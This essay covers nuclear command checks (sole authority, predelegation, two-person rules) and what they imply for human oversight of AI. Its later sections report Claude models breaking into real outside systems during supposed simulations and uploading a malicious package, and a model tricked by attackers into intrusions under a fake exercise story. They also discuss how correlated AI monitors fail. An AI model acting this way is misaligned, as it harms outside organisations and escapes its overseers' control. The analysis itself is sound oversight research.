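Lists of close calls can also make the danger look greater than it was. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that every incident shows a weakness in the chain of controls, and that more incidents mean a greater chance of disaster. But it notes that in most past cases only one or two things went wrong. An incident that left several independent safeguards in place was not very close to a detonation. A simple count treats Minot and Goldsboro alike, even though the Minot crew could not have launched the warheads and only one safety device may have been left at Goldsboro.

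Surprise tests provide better evidence than accidents because they measure the check directly. Raaberg recommended unannounced inspections of nuclear units, covering everyone from the youngest airman to the wing commander. An inspector could also plant a harmless fault, such as a missing sign on a training missile, and count how often a pair finds it. But this would mostly measure how well partners catch honest mistakes. An inspector can't easily run a realistic test of what an officer would do if a trusted colleague suggested breaking the rules together.

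## Why does the rule not bind the person who gives the order?

The technicians, guards and launch officers in these incidents all worked below the president, and none of them could lawfully have used a nuclear weapon without an order. The president can give that order without anyone else's consent, a power called sole authority. The president does not have to consult anyone first and can go ahead even if every adviser objects.

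### Truman's decisions and NSC-30

No such rule existed when the United States bombed Hiroshima, though a 1943 agreement required it to get Britain's consent before using the bomb against a third country. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved the strike order on 25 July 1945, and President Harry Truman never approved it in writing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and wrote the order, later described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

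Truman took control on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 established civilian custody of the bombs, which later helped to enforce this policy, but the government had still not made the policy formal. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, pointed out that the government had never settled who could authorise nuclear use, whether the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acting on their own initiative, or someone else. Truman said that July that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop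 a bomb. In September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left it to the president to decide on nuclear use in a war, whenever he thought a decision was necessary.

NSC-30 was a policy, and Congress has never passed a law on who may order the use of nuclear weapons. In 1950 the White House announced that, "by law", only the president could authorise it. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, that was a mistake, because the Atomic Energy Act covered only the transfer of weapons to the armed forces. Officials later based the power on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Wellerstein considers this a justification after the fact, since the Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war.

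The main argument for sole authority has changed since Truman's time. Truman wanted a civilian to keep generals from using the bomb too readily. Defenders of sole authority now mostly argue that one person can respond to an attack faster than a group. Requiring a second civilian's approval would have served Truman's purpose just as well, but it would slow the response to an attack.

### Who has to cooperate

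Officers at a command centre must authenticate the president's order and send it to the crews, but none of them has a formal veto. William Perry, who was secretary of defense in the 1990s, has confirmed that the secretary only advises and that a determined president could bypass him, though many people believe the secretary must agree to a strike.

These people's opportunity to ask questions depends on who starts the process. Peter Feaver distinguished between cases where the military wakes up the president and cases where the president wakes up the military.

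In the first case, warning of an attack sets the pace. Knight-Boyle describes roughly these steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches almost at once and pass the data to command centres.
2. Warning teams judge how confident they are that the attack is real, and officers bring increasingly senior people into a conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president immediately.
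3. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch.
4. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options, which include waiting.
5. If the president orders a strike, the command centre can send the message to the crews in about a minute.

Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack, and might decide before radars had confirmed it. Some advisers might be impossible to reach. A second official with a veto would be a weak check on a false alarm, because both people would see the same warning and it could mislead them both (a common-cause failure).

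When the president starts the process, there is no incoming missile to force a quick decision. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said he would ask what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. He would not refuse at first, but would tell the president he needed more information. Officers could also call a conference of senior advisers, and military lawyers would review any strike that planners had not already prepared.

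These delays are most useful if the order comes without warning. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle he was not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad, but that there was not "much protection against" one who became erratic during a war. By then, officers would already have a plausible reason to discuss nuclear weapons. Wellerstein also thinks the popular image of a mad president is misleading, because a leader may simply react badly to a crisis or listen to belligerent advisers.

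### Predelegation

The United States has loosened central control when it seemed too slow. In the 1950s it had little early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to distant forces. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation.

In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. He was closely involved in the drafting because he worried about giving commanders too much freedom.

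Formally, the authority still came from the president, but a commander would now decide whether the conditions had been met. The former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg wrote that the Pacific commander in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. The commander had also given subordinates similar permission, and their links to Hawaii often failed too.

Suppose that ten commanders have this permission and each is out of contact 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. At any moment, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one cannot reach a superior. That commander would still have to believe that a major attack had begun, but no superior could correct a mistake.

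In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". But Kennedy kept the instructions that allowed this, and they were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

Orders code-named Furtherance provided for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or only one of the two countries was responsible. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders. Johnson agreed to a more limited response and required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces.

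Later presidents narrowed predelegation further. The last formal permission seems to have ended in 1992. It let the head of NORAD use low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under strict conditions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. The date is uncertain because the details are still secret. Bruce Blair dated the rollback to about 1993, and newspaper sources said in 1998 that some elements survived. Kehler said that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications probably made that conclusion easier to accept.

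A similar problem could arise during a war. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a hypothetical president who orders a small nuclear strike just before leaving the White House by helicopter. Fearing a loss of contact, the president might also release a universal unlock code, which would let crews launch all their missiles. Strategic Command could then order further strikes that the president had never approved. If the president changed course, the government would have to deliver new codes by hand, which often takes a full day at a missile base and could take weeks for a submarine at sea.

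### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a Minuteman launch officer in California in late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president. He asked his instructors how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come from a sane president.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he could not get a satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975.

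General Russell Dougherty later said Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the keys, and so would be judging the order for himself. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, but with a troubled conscience if nobody could tell him what checks there were on the president.

The Air Force had a practical reason to worry about officers like the one Dougherty described. If every launch officer wanted proof of the president's sanity, retaliation would depend on the private doubts of people underground who could not investigate them. But discharging Hering did not answer his question. Hering's partner could confirm that the codes matched, and other crews in the squadron could add their votes, but none of them would have known the president's state of mind. Wellerstein thinks most people would agree that a soldier in a launch centre should not make this judgement, and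 he asks who should make it instead.

### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

The usual answer is that senior officers would refuse the order. American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and to disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order is punishable by up to five years of confinement in peacetime and by death in wartime.

Launch crews are poorly placed to act on this duty because they do not know why the president gave the order, and they presume that an order that comes through the proper channels is legal. The responsibility therefore falls mainly on the senior officer at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command. Kehler found it implausible that these officers would simply carry out an illegal order, but accepted that it was possible.

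The officers who receive the order would judge it by the law of armed conflict. The strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. Weaver said that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million American ones, provided that planners could show it would have that effect. An order can therefore be unwise, or rest on a mistaken forecast, and still seem lawful to the officers. They are not lawyers, though lawyers would probably advise them.

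After reading the testimony from a November 2017 Senate hearing, Wellerstein concluded that the armed forces had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted on an order. The duty to refuse is probably good protection against an absurd order in peacetime, but it is much weaker against a reckless wartime order with a respectable legal argument behind it.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

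Senior officials have reportedly tried twice to make themselves an informal second check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Nixon's behaviour in his last months in office, is said to have told military officials to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle relies for this account on Schlesinger's New York Times obituary, published forty years later.

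The second case is better documented. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was worried about President Donald Trump's behaviour, especially after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if Trump gave a nuclear order. Schlesinger had reportedly gone further by requiring his own approval. Milley defended his actions before a House committee that September.

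Knight-Boyle notes that subordinates had no obligation to follow either man's instructions, and that there might have been little either could do once he knew of an order. Neither president gave such an order, so nobody knows whether officers would have followed those instructions. The national security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman consider it unreliable and constitutionally dangerous to depend on military disobedience without clear legal backing.

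An improvised check could also block a valid order. An officer who spent five minutes looking for Schlesinger during a real attack would have used more than half the available time. In Milley's case, a general was also preparing to step between the president and the weapons, although Truman had created sole authority because he did not trust generals with the decision.

### Other countries

Some other nuclear-armed states have given a second person or a council a role. Wellerstein's comparison dates from 2019, and he warned that much of it is uncertain. It includes these countries:

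| Country | Who gives the order | Reported role for anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister | None; the armed forces have no discretion once they receive the order |
| France | President | A senior military officer on the president's staff holds half of the codes |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | Unclear whether the rest of the council must agree |
| Pakistan | Prime minister since 2010, previously the president, as head of the National Command Authority | Unclear whether other members must agree |
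| China | Heads of two leadership bodies | Both must agree, but one person headed both |
| Israel | Prime minister | The defence minister must also agree |

In China, the requirement for two heads provides no check while the same person holds both posts. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, but Israel reportedly has a rule that another minister takes the second role in that case.

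In France, the officer's half of the codes could let him stop an order, but it is unclear whether he has any right to do so. The same doubt applies to the two officials who hold terminals alongside the Russian president's. If the reports are correct, Israel comes closest to a two-person rule at the top, which suggests that a state that fears surprise attack can consider such a rule practical.

### Should Congress have to authorise first use?

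Most American proposals to require a second consent would let the president retaliate alone and restrict only the first use of nuclear weapons. The oldest idea is to involve Congress. In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums proposed requiring Congress's prior authorisation for first use. In 1975 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested requiring consent from a majority of a committee of congressional leaders, which would be quicker to assemble than the full Congress.

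Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu sponsor the best-known current bill. Its 2017 version required a declaration of war that expressly authorised the nuclear strike. According to the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use* (2017), they first introduced it in 2016, under President Barack Obama, and meant it to apply to every president. They reintroduced it in January 2025.

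Members of Congress do not owe their jobs to the president, so they are a more independent check than a cabinet member. But a public debate could provoke the attack that the president hoped to prevent. Wellerstein doubts that any supporter of these bills expects Congress ever to approve first use, which would make the bills a ban in practice. Such a ban would worry allies who count on an American nuclear response to a conventional invasion. Knight-Boyle adds that limiting how a commander-in-chief uses forces in a war already under way could raise serious constitutional problems.

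Congress has also had trouble stopping wars. In June 2026 it voted to order American troops out of the war with Iran, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. The Steady State and Curlee (2026) pointed out in *Hold Fast* that the resolution did not have the force of law, and the war went on. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, the president could not lawfully strike first if Congress did nothing. To become law, however, the bill would normally need the signature of the president it would restrain.

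### Would legal certification work?

Representative Scott Peters introduced a milder bill in May 2025. It would prohibit a first strike unless the secretary of defense certified to congressional leaders that the order was valid and legal. Betts and Waxman had earlier suggested that the secretary certify that the order was valid and the attorney general certify that it was legal. Their rule would not apply during an enemy attack.

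Certification takes much less time than a vote in Congress, and it would give a worried official a lawful reason to stop the process. The main weakness is that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. Knight-Boyle also considers it undemocratic, and probably unconstitutional, to give unelected officials an effective veto. A legal test would still allow an order that was lawful but foolish.

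According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez's *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026), the Peters bill would leave the president free to act after a nuclear attack, in a declared war or on warning of incoming missiles. A president who believed a false alarm could therefore still launch alone. Vasquez, a Democratic congressman from New Mexico, said Congress should have a say before a first strike. The bill would give Congress an explanation but would not require its agreement.

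### Would a second official be better?

Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists proposed requiring the president to get the agreement of the first two officials in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president cannot dismiss either of them, and the Speaker often belongs to the other party, so they are less likely than a cabinet member to fear for their jobs or share the president's assumptions.

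The strongest argument against them is decapitation, an attack that kills or isolates the leaders. If each of the two had a 20 percent chance of being out of reach after a surprise attack, at least one would be missing 36 percent of the time. An enemy might decide that killing one of them was enough to prevent retaliation. The three scientists would therefore let the president decide alone if the others could not be reached within a reasonable time. That largely solves the problem in an attack, but it gives a president who wants to avoid objections a reason not to try hard to reach them. Someone at the command centre would have to confirm that the calls had been made.

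Other reformers want to make speed less important. Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina have proposed taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning. A president would then have time to consult and to find out whether a reported attack was real. Weaver objected that Minuteman guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off. He also feared that both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and that whichever side finished sooner might be tempted to strike first.

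Knight-Boyle concluded that sole authority may be the best available arrangement for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Wellerstein disagrees and thinks an informal veto may be the worst possibility, because nobody knows in advance whether anyone will use it.

The objections about time and decapitation are convincing for retaliation, but they are much weaker when the president is considering a first strike and no attack is under way. Taking a few hours to find a second official would then rarely endanger the country's ability to retaliate. A consent rule limited to those cases therefore seems workable, preferably with a second person whom the president cannot dismiss. It might still weaken threats of first use on behalf of allies, and the constitutional question is unsettled.

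### Official policy and the Iran war

The Defense Department told Congress in November 2024 that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with this arrangement.

The war with Iran, which began with American strikes on 28 February 2026, revived the argument. Vasquez announced his support for the Peters bill in April. In May, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that Trump had many of the psychological characteristics that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. They wanted both Congress and officials to act as a check, which would again depend partly on informal resistance. Kyrylenko reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to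 Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (2026) that by November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

None of the bills has become law. Markey also drafted an amendment to the fiscal year 2026 defence bill that would limit first use. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters listed Representative Dina Titus's "Restrain Act" alongside his own bill and the Markey–Lieu bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

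The Pentagon is giving the president more nuclear options, but the president would still choose among them alone. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quoted Elbridge Colby, the department's head of policy, as saying in September that it was "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President" for deterring or responding to a nuclear contingency.

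## What do the nuclear checks suggest for human oversight of AI?

Lawmakers and AI companies have copied the two-person rule for a few decisions that involve AI. The European Union will require two people to confirm some facial recognition matches, and the AI company Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its most valuable files. Both rules cover a narrow act that happens at a known moment, and the nuclear rule also works best for such acts. Pairing people is much harder when an AI system takes thousands of small actions, or when it supplies the information both people rely on.

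### Two people to confirm a face

The EU's AI Act contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems. It defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The European Commission says the definition excludes, for example, a facial recognition camera at a stadium entrance, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in.

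Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the competence, training and authority for the task. The American nuclear rule has similar requirements.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so this exception could remove the second person from some of the most serious cases.

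The rule is also not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The most important part of the rule is that the two people must verify the match separately, but the law's explanatory text requires little proof that they do. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 73*, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. A log can show that both people responded, but not whether the second had already seen the first one's answer. Both will also usually be looking at a match the software has picked out. A more informative check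 would give each person the camera image and several similar faces, without marking the software's choice.

The workload should be manageable if the software is accurate. Suppose a system scans 50,000 faces a day and wrongly matches 1 in 10,000. Two people can properly study the five false matches that result. If it wrongly matched 1 in 100, there would be 500 a day, and the second confirmation would probably become a formality. The pair would not catch a wanted person the software missed in either case, because they would never see that face.

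### A second approval for access to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves. Someone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of protection, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. The steps it recommends taking right away include authorising fewer people to access the weights and setting up programmes against insider threats.

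A second approval works well alongside a shorter access list. Suppose each person with access has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights, and a second approver would stop nine attempts in ten.

| People with access | Yearly chance of a successful theft, no second approver | With a second approver |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed how such approvals might work. Nobody would have standing access to the most sensitive systems. An employee who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. In May 2025 the company announced stronger protections for its most capable model, including two-party authorisation for access to the weights. That requirement is probably still in force in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less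 specific and bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels.

A nuclear technician's partner stays in the room and watches every step, but a colleague who gives one of these approvals may never see what the employee does afterwards. Unless somebody also monitors the session, approval controls only who gets access, not how they use it. Stealing a file is also harder to notice than stealing a warhead, because copying leaves the original in place.

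A later RAND report extended the security levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's design and training. These can't be locked up, because they exist in people's heads as well as in code and documents, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The report describes the problem as difficult but not hopeless. Requiring a second person's approval can at most limit who learns these insights in the first place.

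### Torges's three safeguards for military AI

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), published by the Forethought research group, makes more ambitious use of the nuclear record. It starts from the observation that armies depend on obedience but leave a little room for independent judgement. Soldiers can resist a bad order from the top by questioning it if it doesn't fit what they see, carrying it out slowly if it is reckless, or refusing it if it is clearly unlawful.

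Automation removes that resistance step by step. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone can then take over directing the others, and a higher system can direct several lead drones. In the extreme case, one person commands an entirely automated force. A hacker, an official staging a coup, or an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend could control the whole force from that position. Torges thinks the danger grows well before that extreme, as fewer and fewer people control a decisive share of the force.

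He draws three safeguards from nuclear command. The counterparts in the table come from the nuclear practices described earlier.

| Safeguard | What it is for | Nuclear counterpart | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Authentication codes and coded locks | Outsiders and subordinates |
| Containment | One compromised point can't turn the whole force | Several codes, so that one code does not unlock every weapon | Outsiders, subordinates and faulty systems |
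| Soundness of command | Somebody checks the order itself | A second official's consent, or refusal of unlawful orders | The commander |

Containment makes small failures more common but total failures rarer. Suppose a single command system has a 1 percent chance per year of being hacked. If ten separate systems each control a tenth of the force and each carry the same risk, the chance that a hacker takes over at least one rises to almost 10 percent, but the chance of losing more than half the force falls to about two in ten billion. The second figure assumes that the systems have no flaws in common. If a tenth of the hacks exploit a flaw that all ten share, the chance of losing everything is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is still a tenth of the risk with a single system. Torges therefore includes avoiding a shared vulnerability in his definition of containment.

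He expects commanders to accept integrity and containment because both protect their own control. Soundness of command limits what they may order, and it usually requires their agreement. The American record supports him. Presidents approved locks and codes that bound everyone below them, but none has accepted a binding requirement for a second person's consent.

The record is less encouraging about the other two safeguards than Torges suggests. The Navy and the Strategic Air Command both went years without externally held codes, partly because they feared a lock might stop a valid order. Military users of AI may resist authentication and containment for the same reason, especially if an enemy can jam communications.

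Developers could train an automated force to reject plainly unlawful orders, which would restore some of the lost resistance. But a thousand drones running the same model would tend to respond to an order in the same way, whereas a thousand soldiers would divide. A single flaw in the model's judgement could therefore disable the whole force or cause all of it to carry out an illegal order. Whoever wrote the criteria for refusal would also hold much of the power that the safeguard was meant to limit.

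### Too many decisions for two people

AI systems produce far more decisions for people to review than a Minuteman crew, which might wait an entire career for one launch order, would face. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who must approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is "rubber-stamping" rather than deliberating. Over an eight-hour shift, the operator would have about 29 seconds for each. The center contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov's situation in 1983, when he had a single alarm to assess and enough time to question it.

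In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) wrote that American forces using the Maven command system struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. One was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Keating attributed that strike to data that was probably out of date. He also cited reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in Gaza had often rubber-stamped the output of a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

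At that error rate, 1,000 recommendations include 100 mistakes. If a hurried reviewer catches 30 percent of them, 70 get through. A second reviewer who works independently at the same speed would reduce this to 49, which is an improvement but would still be unacceptable for nuclear weapons.

The same problem arises with civilian AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent might run 10,000 commands during a project. If two people each spent ten seconds on every command, the review would take about 56 hours of work, probably more than the agent saved. They would also approve nearly every command, and people stop paying attention in that kind of routine.

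### The Chinese ship and the shared summary

More time would not have helped if both reviewers had read the same wrong summary. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, described such a case. An intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

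Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.
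4. The military prepared to board the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the error and called the boarding off.

Many people must have handled this report, but they did not provide many checks because they all had the same document. The official format made matters worse, since it showed only that the report had come through the proper channel, much as an authentication code does for a launch crew, and not whether the contents were true. Reviewing how the analyst had reached the conclusion finally helped.

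CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The remark that the report "almost started a war" was one source's opinion. Still, the basic sequence of events is plausible. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always hidden their uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

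The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, writes in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these tools can contribute to mistaken targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". A two-person rule on the final decision doesn't address that risk unless at least one of the two people can see the original evidence and has time to read it.

### Two copies of one model

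If people are too slow to review an AI system's actions, a developer could have a second AI system review them. A second system can keep up with the number of actions, but two copies of one model, trained on the same data, are far from independent.

Suppose a reviewing model misses 5 percent of harmful actions. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate but independent errors would cut this to 0.25 percent. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, and 80 percent of the misses have a cause that both copies share, the pair would still miss about 4 percent. The 80 percent is only a guess, but developers could measure the actual share by planting harmful actions and counting how often both copies miss the same one.

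Using a model from another company should help, though perhaps less than one might expect, since companies train on much of the same public text. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) raise a related worry about "algorithmic monoculture" in military staffs, by which they mean the loss of varied thinking when many people depend on shared models. People who think differently can notice things that a shared model can't. An officer who has worked with the same model for years may therefore be a less independent check on it than a newcomer.

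People and models can still work well together. A model can read every line of a log without getting tired, and a person may know something that isn't in the log, for instance that a supposedly isolated test machine has an internet connection.

### Tests that were not simulations

Something similar has happened. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

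In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

In NORAD's false alarm of 1979, officers mistook an exercise for a real attack. Here the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as an exercise. The remedy is similar in both cases. A second copy of Claude with the same instructions would have started from the same false premise, as would a human reviewer who had read only the description of the test. Someone who checked the network connection itself could have found the fault. A block on outside connections would have been better still, because it would have worked even if everyone involved had misunderstood the setting.

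An attacker can also supply a false premise on purpose. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations, and people stepped in at only a handful of points. The people in the loop were the attackers, so requiring more human approval would not have stopped the attack. An authentication code is meant for this situation. If the model had needed proof that each target's owner had authorised the exercise, the attackers could not have relied on a convincing story alone.

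Anthropic's account of its own incidents is frank, but the company was assessing itself. In October 2026 an outside evaluation organisation, METR, reviewed Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

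METR's review shows what a more independent checker can contribute. METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But it still depended on Anthropic for its evidence, and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It also published its view about three months after the date the claim referred to. METR was more like an inspector than the holder of a second key, because its disagreement alone would not have stopped anything.

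### A short list of irreversible acts

Many of these difficulties shrink if only a few irreversible acts need two people's approval. Publishing a model's weights is one example, because others will have copied them within hours. Giving an AI system control of weapons, or permission to delete its own activity logs, might be others. Such decisions are rare enough for two people to study them independently, and an hour's delay seldom matters.

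If five of an agent's 10,000 commands are irreversible, two people could each spend half an hour reviewing each of those five, for a total of five hours of work. The review of all 10,000 commands described earlier would take 56 hours, with each person spending ten seconds per command.

In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require a minimum level of human involvement in one class of irreversible acts, decisions to use lethal force. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons have real advantages, particularly where communications have failed. But it argues that under those same conditions AI is most fragile, operators are most inclined to trust it, and no human is there to step in. The drawback of such a requirement is that a weapon that has to wait for a person will sometimes miss its chance when the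 link is down.

Somebody also has to decide which acts belong on the list. An agent that classifies its own actions can make an honest mistake. The Claude models' instructions had described the setting as a simulation, where uploading a harmful package would be reversible. The list should therefore depend on what the command can do, regardless of how the agent's instructions describe the setting. Any upload to a public repository would need approval, even in a test.

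A series of small steps can also add up to an irreversible result. An agent might create an account, give it permissions and later use it to copy files, and no single step would look serious. Nuclear forces deal with this through no-lone zones, which control access as well as actions. The equivalent for AI would be to keep agents out of the most sensitive systems unless two people agree to admit them for a particular task.

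With those additions, the analogy seems sound for a short list of actions, and applying the two-person rule to them is probably its best use in AI. The rest of an agent's work needs other safeguards, such as restricted permissions, backups for undoing mistakes, and reviews of a sample of its actions.

### AI in nuclear warning

AI may also weaken the human checks on nuclear weapons themselves. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not limit how much AI may shape the information on which a leader bases that decision.

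The German writer Axel Fersen (2026) points out in *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht* ("The human at the key is not enough") that a launch crew could still carry out an authentic order based on a false picture created with AI. In that case, both governments would have kept their promise.

Early warning currently gets much of its reliability from checking satellites against radars. Suppose each produces a convincing false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, independently of the other. Both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose one AI system interprets the data from both, and a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from that system misreading both at once. Both would then appear to show an attack on the same day about once in 27 years. The president and an adviser would each see two sensors in agreement, without knowing that a single program had misread both.

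The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders could have days or weeks to look into a threat in some situations. But in the few minutes that launch on warning allows, nobody is likely to ask for the raw data.

AI could also improve warning, for example by detecting that an apparent attack doesn't match another sensor's data. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their earlier article, which found both opportunities and risks in bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command. A model gives officers more information if it adds its own assessment to two sensor readings they can still see separately, but less if it replaces those readings with a single summary.

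The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, thinks promises of human control are not enough. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams wrote that AI was already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. She questioned what meaningful human control would mean if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or had to use AI just to keep up. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

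Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out periodic fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent reviews of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She warns that both assumptions may fail for AI. Reviewers would also need unusual expertise, because people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

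Jeane Kirkpatrick's 1992 commission, which led to the coded safes on American submarines, is a good precedent for such a review. The safes took five years to reach the whole fleet, but AI models can change substantially within months, so the review would have to examine how commanders approve each new version as well as the version in use.
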